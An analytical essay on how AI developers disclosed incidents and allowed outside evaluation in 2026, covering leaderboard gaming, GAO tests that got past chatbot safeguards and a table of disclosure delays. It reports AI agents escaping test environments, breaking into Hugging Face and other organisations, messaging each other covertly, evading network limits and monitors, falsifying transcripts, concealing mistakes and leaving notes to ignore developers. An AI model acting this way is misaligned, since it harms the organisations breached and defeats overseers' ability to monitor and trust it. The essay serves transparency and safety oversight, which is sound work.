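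Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some developers had tested several versions of a model on Chatbot Arena under false names. The researchers collected random pairings from the site between January and March 2025 and worked out which company had made each unnamed model. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the leaderboard for models that interpret images. Google had 10. They found none from academic laboratories. According to the paper's conference abstract, Meta then made one model public, in second place, while the scores of the others stayed private.

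Testing many variants and publishing the best result raises the expected score even if all the variants are equally good, just as repeating a safety test makes a lucky pass more likely. The size of the gain is disputed. Singh and colleagues estimated it with a simulation but give two inconsistent figures: about 100 points from testing 10 variants, and about 50 points from testing 20.

Arena, the company that runs the site, replied that the gain was about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes and would shrink to zero as visitors cast new votes. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the researchers' simulation only drew scores from a bell curve. A wider curve produces a bigger gain, and the researchers had chosen the width.

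The two sides also disagree about what counts as a distortion. A developer with 27 variants may pick one that scored well by luck, or one that really is better. Arena counts only luck as bias, and argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. Singh and colleagues reply in effect that rivals who submit a single model don't get this help, so a developer with weaker models overall can rank above one with stronger models.

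Singh and colleagues also ran a test on the real Arena site. They submitted the same model twice under different names, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Arena correctly pointed out that the first pair of scores was within the margin of error, but a developer that picks its best score is exploiting such chance differences.

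A rough calculation helps reconcile the estimates. The first experiment had margins of error of about 20 points either way, wide enough that the best of 27 identical models would on average score about 20 points too high. Four times as many votes would halve that excess to about 10 points, close to Arena's figure. The gain from luck is therefore probably modest and temporary, though it is largest around a model's launch, when most people are looking.

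Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Arena, also known as LMArena, denied favouring large companies. It said that it had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024 and had helped Cohere test nine of them. Under LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025), any developer may test several variants, and scores stay marked as preliminary until enough people have voted after the release. This removes most of the effect of luck on the scores. However, developers can still withdraw a variant, and only they receive its results. The blogger Simon Willison had criticised Arena's first response for ignoring this point, because unpublished scores would help people judge how well a company builds models.

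The case shows that large developers test many variants and publish few of the scores when the rules allow it. It is not direct evidence about safety tests, because the leaderboard measures how much people like a model's answers. Outsiders could count the variants only because the voting took place in public. They would not see 27 variants that a developer ran through a biological weapons test on its own machines.

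### Testing released models without permission

Outsiders can also test the products on sale without relying on the reports. The GAO tested four chatbots without the developers' knowledge, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). The companies therefore could not prepare a special version or veto the findings.

Investigators randomly assigned two chatbots to a bombing scenario and two others to a scenario about an attack on the electrical grid. MeriTalk reports that all four refused some requests or otherwise resisted, but each eventually supplied usable information. The investigators combined this information with outside sources and their own experience to produce attack plans, then checked the plans by consulting experts and visiting the sites. They judged the plans "largely viable", despite errors such as misplaced roads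 on a map.

According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026), the GAO acknowledged several limits to its chatbot tests. It ran too few trials to draw statistical conclusions, and the chatbots faced different scenarios, so the results cannot be used to rank them. It did not test whether an attack would succeed. It also did not compare the chatbots with an ordinary internet search, so the tests cannot show how much the chatbots added to what an attacker could already find. OpenAI complained that the report did not always separate ChatGPT's contribution from the investigators'.

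FAR.AI calls these tests after safeguards. They show that a determined person could get past the protections on all four products, which a refusal rate in a system card would not show. But they do not show that the companies concealed anything, because the developers may have known about such weaknesses and disclosed them in general terms.

The findings were also months old when they were published, and the companies had since changed their products. OpenAI reran the requests that had produced 325 of the responses on GPT-6 Astra and reported more refusals and safer answers. The GAO's report contains no independent verification of this result, so the public again relies on the developer's own test for the newer model.

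Results also depend on who the testers pretend to be and how hard they try to get past a chatbot's safeguards. In late 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN tested ten chatbots using accounts that posed as 13-year-old boys planning violence. Eight were willing to help, and only Claude reliably discouraged the user, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. A few months later, GAO investigators, who had set out to defeat the safeguards, got usable information from Claude too.

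Independent testers may also leave their findings unpublished. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking several AI systems in an exercise run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and found 139 new ways around the safeguards. The institute never published the report on the exercise. People familiar with the matter said it held the report back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. The institute declined to comment, and the reason is unconfirmed.

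## Cases in which the public learned late

Incidents are harder to hide than bad test results because they can leave traces on other people's computers. Several incidents from 2026 have known dates, which show roughly how long disclosure took.

How long the public waits depends on how long the developer takes to notice what its models did and whether it then decides to tell anyone. The table separates these two delays where the dates allow, because slow detection is a monitoring problem, while staying quiet about a known event is a choice about disclosure. All dates are in 2026 unless marked otherwise, and ranges are given where an event's exact day is unknown.

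| Case | Event | Developer knew | Victim or authority learned | Public learned, and from whom | Event to public | Knowledge to public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July (warning signs from 26 May) | Hugging Face found the break-in itself and learned of OpenAI's role on 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face; OpenAI's role on 21 July from OpenAI | 8–10 days for OpenAI's role | 1 day |
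| Claude models break into three organisations | Earliest in April | Late July | Unknown | 30 July, from Anthropic | 91–120 days for the earliest | Probably 9 days or less |
| OpenAI agent opens files on an Australian Medicare portal | June | Unknown | After 84 days | 24 September, from Australia's prime minister | 86–115 days | Unknown |
| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki | Spring | Unknown | Unknown | Early September, from Reuters | About 3–6 months | Unknown |
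| Incident in a Google test | May | Unknown | Unknown | September, from the press | About 3–5 months | Unknown |
| OpenAI's six misalignment cases | October 2025 onwards | 25 May to 9 August, for the five with known dates | Unknown | 16 September, from OpenAI | About 11 months for the oldest | 38–114 days |
| OpenAI model evades network limits in training | 20 September | 20 September | Unknown | Within about a week, from OpenAI | About a week | About a week |

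### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, disclosed it before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, describes an intrusion that an autonomous AI agent carried out from start to finish. The company did not know whose agent it was and had reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. They had escaped from a test of their hacking ability and searched for the answers.

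According to OpenAI's technical report from August, an alert on 19 July led its staff to investigate the test, and on 20 July they found evidence linking it to the break-in. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July, which is about as soon as anyone could ask for.

However, OpenAI had little to gain from silence by then. Hugging Face had already published, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their own evidence, so they might soon have identified the source themselves. OpenAI's speed here is weak evidence of how it would handle an incident that no victim was investigating.

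The one-day figure also depends on whose knowledge counts as the company's. Around 26 May, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents in training leaving each other messages and reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June, an alert led staff to the message board and the hacking test, but the people on call advised that the test could continue. After another alert on 5 July, staff discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service. Staff shut the service down, made repairs and told the software's maker about the flaw. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July, four days before the break-in began. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its importance when the tests resumed.

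If the delay is counted from 26 May, the public waited 56 days for OpenAI's first statement. It waited 71 days to hear about the message board, which OpenAI first described at a security conference on 5 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. For several weeks the information was inside the company but had not reached anyone who would have acted on it, so a rule that counts from when managers learn of a problem would have missed most of this delay.

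OpenAI released the remaining details in stages. Executives at other AI companies pressed for more information, and on 24 July OpenAI promised a report without giving a date, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). On 28 July, OpenAI added that the models had also used accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more in other tests. It published its full 37-page report on 26 August, 36 days after its first statement.

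Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that state law may not have required OpenAI to report the break-in. They also list questions the public could not answer in July, such as how long OpenAI took to detect the attack and whether it had seen similar incidents before. The August report answered both. OpenAI's July statement had called the incident unprecedented and did not mention the warnings from May and June, perhaps because the company had not yet connected them. Judging a disclosure by the date of its first announcement can therefore make it look more complete than it was. METR and Redwood Research, another private safety organisation, reviewed the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request, but their review covered only 7 to 13 July, so it is not an independent check on the earlier warnings.

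### Breaches that nobody had noticed

Prompted by OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). It announced this on 30 July. The earliest incident dated from April, but nobody spotted it until late July, according to Forrester's *Four AI Escapes Just Redefined “Responsible AI”*.

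Almost all of this delay came before Anthropic knew about the incidents. The earliest had gone unnoticed for about three months, but if Anthropic's review began after OpenAI's statement of 21 July, it took at most nine days to publish its findings. A strict deadline for reporting known incidents would therefore have made little difference, though a duty to check test logs promptly might have brought the case to light in April or May.

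Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations. Neither had detected the activity, so they could not have reported it. Hugging Face caught its intruder within days, but it may be the exception among victims.

OpenAI's disclosure of its incident also helped other people know what to look for. On 4 August, OpenAI disclosed another case, uncovered by the security testing company Irregular. Models that had mistakenly been given internet access broke into a real website because it had the same name as a fictional company in the exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) also covers an incident at the UK AI Security Institute, whose test agent had interacted with real users of the code-sharing site GitHub. The institute worked with GitHub to notify them. Meta made a similar disclosure, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer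 (2026). The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* also names the Chinese developer Moonshot AI among the companies that reported such incidents months afterwards.

### Incidents that other people revealed

In June, an OpenAI agent got into a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency that pays health and social benefits, and opened public and non-public files. OpenAI took 84 days to notify the agency, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach on 24 September.

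If the 84 days run from the breach, the agency found out between 24 August and 22 September. The Australian government then told the public within a month, and perhaps within two days, so most of the delay came before the government knew. Outsiders don't know when OpenAI discovered the breach, so they cannot tell how much of the delay was due to slow detection and how much to slow disclosure. OpenAI may have known since June, or it may have found the breach in the log review that followed the Hugging Face break-in.

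According to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, Reuters reported in early September that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring, and that company officials knew but chose not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. Both reasons may have been sincere, but OpenAI made that judgement alone, and nobody outside the company could question it until Reuters reported the episode.

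OpenAI acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a library of free software, only after third parties had reported it publicly. In September, after a press report, Google similarly confirmed an incident from a test in May.

Companies and governments can also disagree about what counts as a breach. On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with US government websites, including two Securities and Exchange Commission sites. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI did not consider any of these actions breaches. *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (Anews, 2026) reports that Albanese took the same news as confirmation of "dozens" of cases in which agents had accessed information without authorisation. If a company reports only breaches, how much the public learns depends on how the company defines a breach.

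Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the company had not been as fast as it would have liked. He said it had to make sense of "petabytes of agent activity logs" and work with the affected organisations, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*. This is a reasonable explanation for delays in describing a complicated attack, but it does not explain the wiki case, in which officials already knew what had happened.

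### OpenAI's six reports

After the wiki story, OpenAI said it would develop criteria for reporting unauthorised activity that fell short of a security breach. On 16 September it published a disclosure framework and six case reports. In one case, an unreleased model had written instructions in its working notes to ignore messages from its developer, and OpenAI found 27 such notes. In others, models concealed mistakes, invented data, used someone else's exposed credentials, or uploaded files to the public internet without permission.

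OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes the incidents as behaviour observed in the last six months, but some were older. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, date the earliest to October 2025. That appears to be a case in which a model uploaded a file so that it could cite it as a source, and OpenAI discovered it only on 25 May, about seven months later. OpenAI then took almost four more months to publish it.

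Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives discovery dates for five of the six cases. OpenAI discovered three on 25 May, one on 9 July and one on 9 August, so the lags to publication were 114, 69 and 38 days. These are the best available measurements of how long a developer took to disclose misbehaviour when no victim or journalist was pressing it to, but they come from one company, which chose the cases.

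Under the new framework, OpenAI aims to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Even the fastest of the five cases was published about 27 business days after discovery, so meeting these targets would be a large improvement. Complex cases, especially those involving third parties, go on a longer track. According to CNA, the Hugging Face break-in would have gone on that track, so the framework sets the loosest timetable for the most serious incidents. OpenAI says it may issue an early notice in such cases.

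Under the framework, any employee can flag a case, and one who disagrees with a decision not to publish can take it to senior leadership. An incident can qualify even if it caused no harm and is not part of a wider pattern, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. The wiki episode would probably have qualified. But OpenAI staff decide what to release, and no outsider sees the cases they reject.

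OpenAI called the six reports an initial set and cautioned that they covered neither all known cases nor the full range of severity. It also warned readers not to infer from them how often its models misbehave. A list of every flagged case and the decision on each, even with no other details, would let outsiders see what share OpenAI publishes.

A new case followed within days, on 20 September, when a model in training got around network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed and the training run continued for another two and a half hours. The public knew within about a week, much sooner than in the earlier cases, although OpenAI was under intense scrutiny that month and might have disclosed it quickly even without a framework.

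### Bad news that developers volunteered

A list of late disclosures omits cases in which a developer published damaging findings without being asked. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents that METR found in public documents, and METR believes most of them happened during real use. Twenty-one came from Anthropic's system cards, including 13 from the Mythos Preview card, and the other three came from an OpenAI blog post.

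A developer that discloses more than its rivals can look worse than they do. Anthropic has the most incidents on METR's list, but the list includes only incidents that companies described in enough detail, so a developer that published nothing would have no incidents counted against it. METR also lists two incidents that companies shared with it on condition of anonymity, which shows that developers will sometimes tell an evaluator about incidents they do not want publicly linked to them.

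OpenAI published an unflattering account of one of its long-running models in July, the same week it admitted to the Hugging Face break-in. Among other things, the model had left its test environment to submit its work to a public project. Zvi, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, is somewhat reassured that the models mostly escaped to report that they had finished a task, so their developers could notice. He adds that if models also escape for other reasons, nobody may ever find out. This applies to every case in the table, since a developer can disclose only what it has detected.

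Developers have also held models back and given reasons. On 28 July, OpenAI announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. It had never planned to release that model, so it gave up relatively little. It gave up more in September, when it stopped training its most capable models and promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills in November that the company had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security, though the spokesperson was answering a reporter's questions.

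### Cases that never came out

The dated cases show that lags of several months occur at more than one company. They cannot be used to estimate the typical lag, because late and embarrassing disclosures attract more attention than prompt ones, and the table includes these cases partly because they were late.

Another bias works in the opposite direction, making developers look quicker to disclose than they are. Suppose ten incidents happen in June. Developers disclose five after one month and three after four months, and never disclose the other two. Somebody who counts in September finds five cases with an average lag of one month, and might conclude that developers are quick and open. By December the count would be eight cases, with an average lag of just over two months. The two undisclosed incidents are missing from both counts, and nothing in the data would show that they exist.

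For the same reason, short lags among recent incidents do not prove that disclosure is improving. Incidents from the autumn of 2026 that developers will disclose only in 2027 are still missing from the record. A fair comparison would have to wait until recent incidents have had as much time to be disclosed as older ones.

The number of incidents that developers do not disclose is therefore unknown. Someone could estimate it by randomly sampling a developer's internal logs and checking how many of the serious events had become public. Anthropic's review of 141,000 runs was a search of this kind, but Anthropic searched its own records and published the result itself.

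### What unnamed insiders add

Staff who talk to journalists are one of the few sources on incidents that remain private. On 26 September, Mills (2026) reported in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, an article for the news site Axios, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Her sources mentioned models that escaped from test environments, hijacked websites or tried to avoid monitoring. Many of the cases had not become public.

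Some shorter retellings left out several of the article's caveats. The total includes failed attempts as well as successful ones. Some cases came from tests in which the companies deliberately tried to make models misbehave, and most are not known to have caused any harm outside the company. Tom's Hardware, Anews and Mother Jones soon repeated the figure, but all three took it from Axios, so their articles do not confirm it.

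The figure is plausible and less alarming than it sounds. According to Mills' sources, the companies conduct at least hundreds of thousands of test runs, and OpenAI says it reviewed millions of runs after the Hugging Face break-in. If 1% of two million runs contained something problematic, there would be 20,000 cases. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 reports a similar rate. The model tried to escape from its test environment in 1.5% of runs in an adversarial experiment where the task was otherwise impossible.

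Serious incidents seem to be much rarer. Anthropic's review found three break-ins, about one for every 47,000 runs. That rate is not a reliable estimate for other companies or kinds of test. But it shows why a total that combines failed attempts with real intrusions is hard to interpret unless readers also know how many runs the companies examined and how many cases were severe.

It is also debatable whether all these cases were secret. The Opus 5.5 card reported how often the model tried to escape in one experiment, but did not describe each attempt. Publishing a rate for each kind of misbehaviour may be the only practical way to report thousands of minor events, as long as the developer describes the serious ones individually.

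Neither company disputed the number in its comments to Mills. OpenAI's spokesperson talked about the pause in training, and Anthropic had commissioned an outside safety organisation to examine its models' behaviour. Earlier leaks give some reason to take such reports seriously. Calcalist's *OpenAI uncovers more rogue AI incidents as scrutiny of frontier models intensifies* reports that, around the end of July, unnamed sources told Reuters that OpenAI's review had found more cases of agents escaping containment. OpenAI disclosed several more incidents over the following two months.

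The second Axios report, published on 24 November, makes broader claims. Sources told Mills about the debate over keeping future models for internal use, and said that the most advanced internal models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the companies should stop training new models altogether. Employees also feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

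Public documents support parts of this account. OpenAI has confirmed that an unreleased research model, more capable than its public ones, drove the Hugging Face attack. Its September case reports describe models that left themselves instructions to conceal mistakes. No published test result supports the central claim, that the newest models may be too dangerous to release. That claim is a judgement by people who may have seen the evidence, and readers cannot tell how many sources worked on the tests and how many heard about them from colleagues. Worried employees are also more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter.

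OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic replied that it might hold back "even when it costs us". Neither reply confirms or denies that a particular model failed a particular test. US Representative Greg Casar said that Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. If the employees testified under their own names, legislators could at least ask each of them what they had seen firsthand.

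## What outside evaluators may see and publish

An independent evaluator with access to a company's logs and staff would be a better source than an anonymous employee, if the company lets the evaluator publish. Anthropic and OpenAI each let such evaluators into their offices in 2026, but on quite different terms.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators usually work on the developer's premises. Most earlier outside testing used a remote connection to the model, which shows how the model answers but not how the company monitors and restrains the models it uses internally.

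### Three weeks at Anthropic

METR carried out the first embedded assessment in March 2026. As METR explains in *Red-Teaming Anthropic's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), one staff member, David Rein, spent three weeks looking for ways around some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. Anthropic gave him substantial access, and its staff answered questions throughout. METR does not mention Anthropic refusing any request.

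Rein wrote a 26-page report for Anthropic. Some of his METR colleagues received a redacted version, and the public got a short announcement on 26 March. The announcement disclosed that he had found several new vulnerabilities, that Anthropic had fixed some, and that none severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's own report on sabotage risks from Opus 4.6.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gave more detail in May. Rein had concluded that an agent inside Anthropic could sometimes have set up an unmonitored operation if it knew enough about the monitoring, though models at the time usually did not know enough. The March announcement was consistent with this conclusion, but few readers would have guessed it from the announcement alone. The delay of five to nine weeks may have been justified, since publishing details of unrepaired weaknesses could have helped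 someone exploit them.

The May report covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies answered a long questionnaire and shared non-public information, and METR did not need their approval to publish, according to Charnock and colleagues. However, METR removed some supporting context without marking each omission. For the public, METR went from being close to an evaluator barred from publishing in March to being much closer to one that publishes by May.

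The assessment was also limited to one person examining part of one company's systems, and neither side had committed to a second visit. Charnock and colleagues warn that developers may commission one-off reviews when they expect good results and avoid them when scrutiny would be most useful.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI brought in outside investigators after the break-in at Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and the terms they worked under. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is Redwood Research's chief scientist. They took no payment from OpenAI, but their analysis used free access to its models worth about $400,000.

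OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could examine, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. These did not cover how the agents' behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI had investigated the incident. METR had published its own guidance on such investigations on 28 July, the day before the first visit began. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wanted investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents. For the most thorough investigations, it also suggested experiments that remove parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. The OpenAI investigation could do little of this because the origins of the behaviour were out of scope.

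The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, because the data arrived in stages. They started with about 80 transcripts of agents' work that OpenAI had selected. They asked for more and received about 200, along with a full copy of the agents' message board, which arrived late on the last day of the first visit. In their first draft, they warned that they could not draw confident conclusions.

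OpenAI invited the investigators back in early August. They then found signs that their transcripts covered only a minority of the agents' activity, and OpenAI's own check put the share at about 30%. For the third visit, in mid-August, OpenAI supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. These came from a simple search whose method the investigators knew. Together, the old and new transcripts covered a little over 90% of the activity on the message board.

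The extra data changed what the public learned. The investigators discovered only on the third visit that agents had falsified small parts of their own transcripts. If the work had ended after two days, as planned, their report would have missed this.

OpenAI had practical reasons for the delay. Its own investigation was still under way, and it told the outside investigators that a full set of data would take substantial time to assemble. But the investigators had some leverage because they had offered to publish using the incomplete data, provided they could describe the gaps. OpenAI had invited them to give an independent account, and it had little to gain from a report that began by warning that most of the evidence was missing.

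The investigators could not query the unreleased model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it and said that its own researchers could not use it either. They could ask OpenAI for data but could not search its systems themselves. They also had far more material than three people could read, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. They checked as much of the agents' work as they could, found errors, and could not rule out that the agents had misled them.

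### What OpenAI removed, and what the investigators softened

The agreement let the investigators describe the scope and terms of their work in general language, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. Almost everything an investigator learns inside a company is non-public, so OpenAI formally had something close to a veto over what they published.

In practice, OpenAI allowed a long and often unflattering report. It removed some figures and some context about how it had trained and used the main model. It also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the investigators' private report. The investigators paraphrased other passages and marked the paraphrases. At the top of the report, they stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

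Readers who trust the investigators can use this statement to judge roughly how much the missing material matters, but it does not cover what the investigators chose to leave out or tone down. They changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. In a footnote, they said they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting.

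The investigators stand by their conclusions, and their openness about the pressure is a reason to trust them. But the pressure would have remained even if OpenAI had given up every right to redact, because a developer can choose not to invite outside investigators again. A contract that guarantees investigators editorial control therefore solves only part of the problem.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* was also posted on the discussion site LessWrong, where a commenter criticised OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted outside investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States.

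The terms did let the investigators give their opinions. That same week, one of them called the attack "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, making clear that this was a personal view. The OpenAI investigation was closer to a case where the evaluator publishes than to one where the evaluator is barred from publishing, because OpenAI used its powers sparingly and readers knew what those powers were.

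### The dispute over editorial control

In September 2026, both companies promised to go further. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting a team of outside reviewers with ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of its internal risk assessors. He said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that evaluators should have "editorial independence".

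In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control in private negotiations over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. Two people familiar with the talks said that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic's position towards some evaluators seemed to have changed by 8 October. The sources were anonymous, and the companies disputed parts of the account.

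Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with would control their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got used to working together.

A right to comment on a report is easy to defend, since a newcomer may misunderstand a complicated system. A right to approve the report is harder to justify, because comments can already correct mistakes and redactions can protect secrets. Approval mainly adds the power to block a report that is accurate and contains no secrets. The right to approve also gives a new evaluator a reason to please Anthropic, because a good relationship could lead to more freedom later.

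The first test may be Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, which Anthropic named in September as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic and Faculty were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report. If Anthropic counts Faculty as a new evaluator, Faculty's first reports will need Anthropic's approval.

OpenAI told Reuters that it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said it normally redacts confidential information and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. How much evaluators can publish therefore depends on what counts as confidential. Reuters saw a contract of a kind that AI companies already use with some evaluators. It can bar the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. An evaluator under such a contract could have full control over its report's conclusions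 but be unable to publish the evidence for them.

Companies have legitimate reasons to protect trade secrets. Another person who knew about past dealings with the companies told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can overlap with what readers need to judge a model's risk. A likely example is how OpenAI trained the model behind the Hugging Face attack, because those details could help a competitor but could also help explain why the model behaved as it did.

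Developers also have legal worries. Charnock and colleagues note that a court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. An evaluator's notes could likewise become evidence against a developer. Developers that refuse all embedded assessments would avoid this risk.

The companies have discussed other safeguards against leaks, including having employees watch the evaluators work and banning evaluators from working at two developers at once. Staff may be less candid with an evaluator if a colleague is listening. If the ban applied to whole organisations, a group such as METR could not keep teams at Anthropic and OpenAI at the same time. This would make it harder to compare the companies, or to verify one company's warnings for the other.

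### The evaluators' own conditions

In September, evaluators set out their minimum conditions in a public letter that more than 200 researchers have signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. It calls for independent control of findings, broad access to AI companies and protection from retaliation. That protection matters because a developer can punish an unwelcome report without breaking any promise about editing it. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", even if nobody says so.

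Charnock and colleagues also draw on conditions from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations. Under these conditions, evaluators should have full editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest and avoid significant commercial ties with the companies they assess. A developer should never make payment depend on the result. Charnock and colleagues would add a contractual promise not to sue evaluators for good-faith work within the agreed scope, and protect evaluators' rights as whistleblowers. They also suggest a waiting period before evaluators can take jobs with developers they have assessed.

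At least one member of the forum, SecureBio, already publishes independently of the developers. It tests models for biological risks and has released reports on pre-release assessments, including one on GPT-5.5, which shows that an evaluator can have early access and still publish independently. But SecureBio does not work inside the developer, so it probably sees fewer secrets than an embedded evaluator would.

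None of these conditions binds a developer that hasn't agreed to them, and official standards are still taking shape. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) shows that in June its AI Office was still asking experts how independent and qualified outside evaluators should be. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that President Trump signed with leading AI executives in late September and called "morally binding", lists independent evaluation among its four safety measures. It contains no rules on how evaluators should work, so a review that the developer edits heavily might still satisfy it.

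### Government testers

Governments can also test models before release, and they may have less to fear from offending a developer. But the public learns the results only if governments publish them or let someone else do so.

In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to give the federal government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Officials finished a voluntary framework for testing the models by the start of August. The Information reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbied for the reviews to also cover competitors such as Meta and SpaceXAI, which suggests they saw being reviewed alone as a disadvantage.

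The White House had still not released the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders did not know what standards the government applied. Neither the government nor the companies had to publish results or disclose that a company had taken part. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that prominent organisations on the left and the right asked the White House to release the framework.

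The tests can still be useful despite this secrecy. Officials may find flaws that a developer fixes before release, or learn about dangers that the government needs to prepare for. There are also good reasons to keep some methods and findings secret, but they hardly apply to a list of participants or a general description of the standards.

Sam Altman said that OpenAI had submitted Astra for review and called the process "productive". His remark does not show that Astra passed, or even that the framework has a pass mark. To the public, the US tests resemble the gagged evaluator, and readers cannot properly allow for the gag because they do not know its terms. By contrast, the AAIMES Network of government testing institutes writes that "the default posture should be to maximize transparency".

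The UK AI Security Institute publishes more, but it has no guaranteed access. Anthropic did not let it test Mythos 5.1 before the model's launch on 1 September, although similar US bodies had access. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to the model.

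Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share their next models with the institute until US authorities had tested them. The request covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September. Neither company answered ITPro's questions about it. An unnamed US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The institute tested Astra before its release, which fits the official's claim if US testers went first.

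If the request stands, the public could learn less, even if American officials test every model thoroughly. OpenAI's system card for Astra includes results from the UK institute, but nobody has to publish results from the US framework. The institute can still test Opus 5.5 as a customer, but it would need Anthropic's help to test a version without safeguards. Mythos 5.1 is available only to approved partners, so the institute may not be able to test it at all.

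### Four levels of publication

Charnock and colleagues distinguish four levels of public disclosure for an embedded assessment. These levels also fit other kinds of outside testing, and the examples below match them only approximately.

| Level | What the public learns | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No information | Nothing, not even that a review took place | A review under the US framework that neither side mentions |
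| Statement | Which developer had a review, when and why | Altman's remark about Astra, though with less detail |
| Summary report | Main findings, access, limits and recommendations | METR's March announcement about Anthropic |
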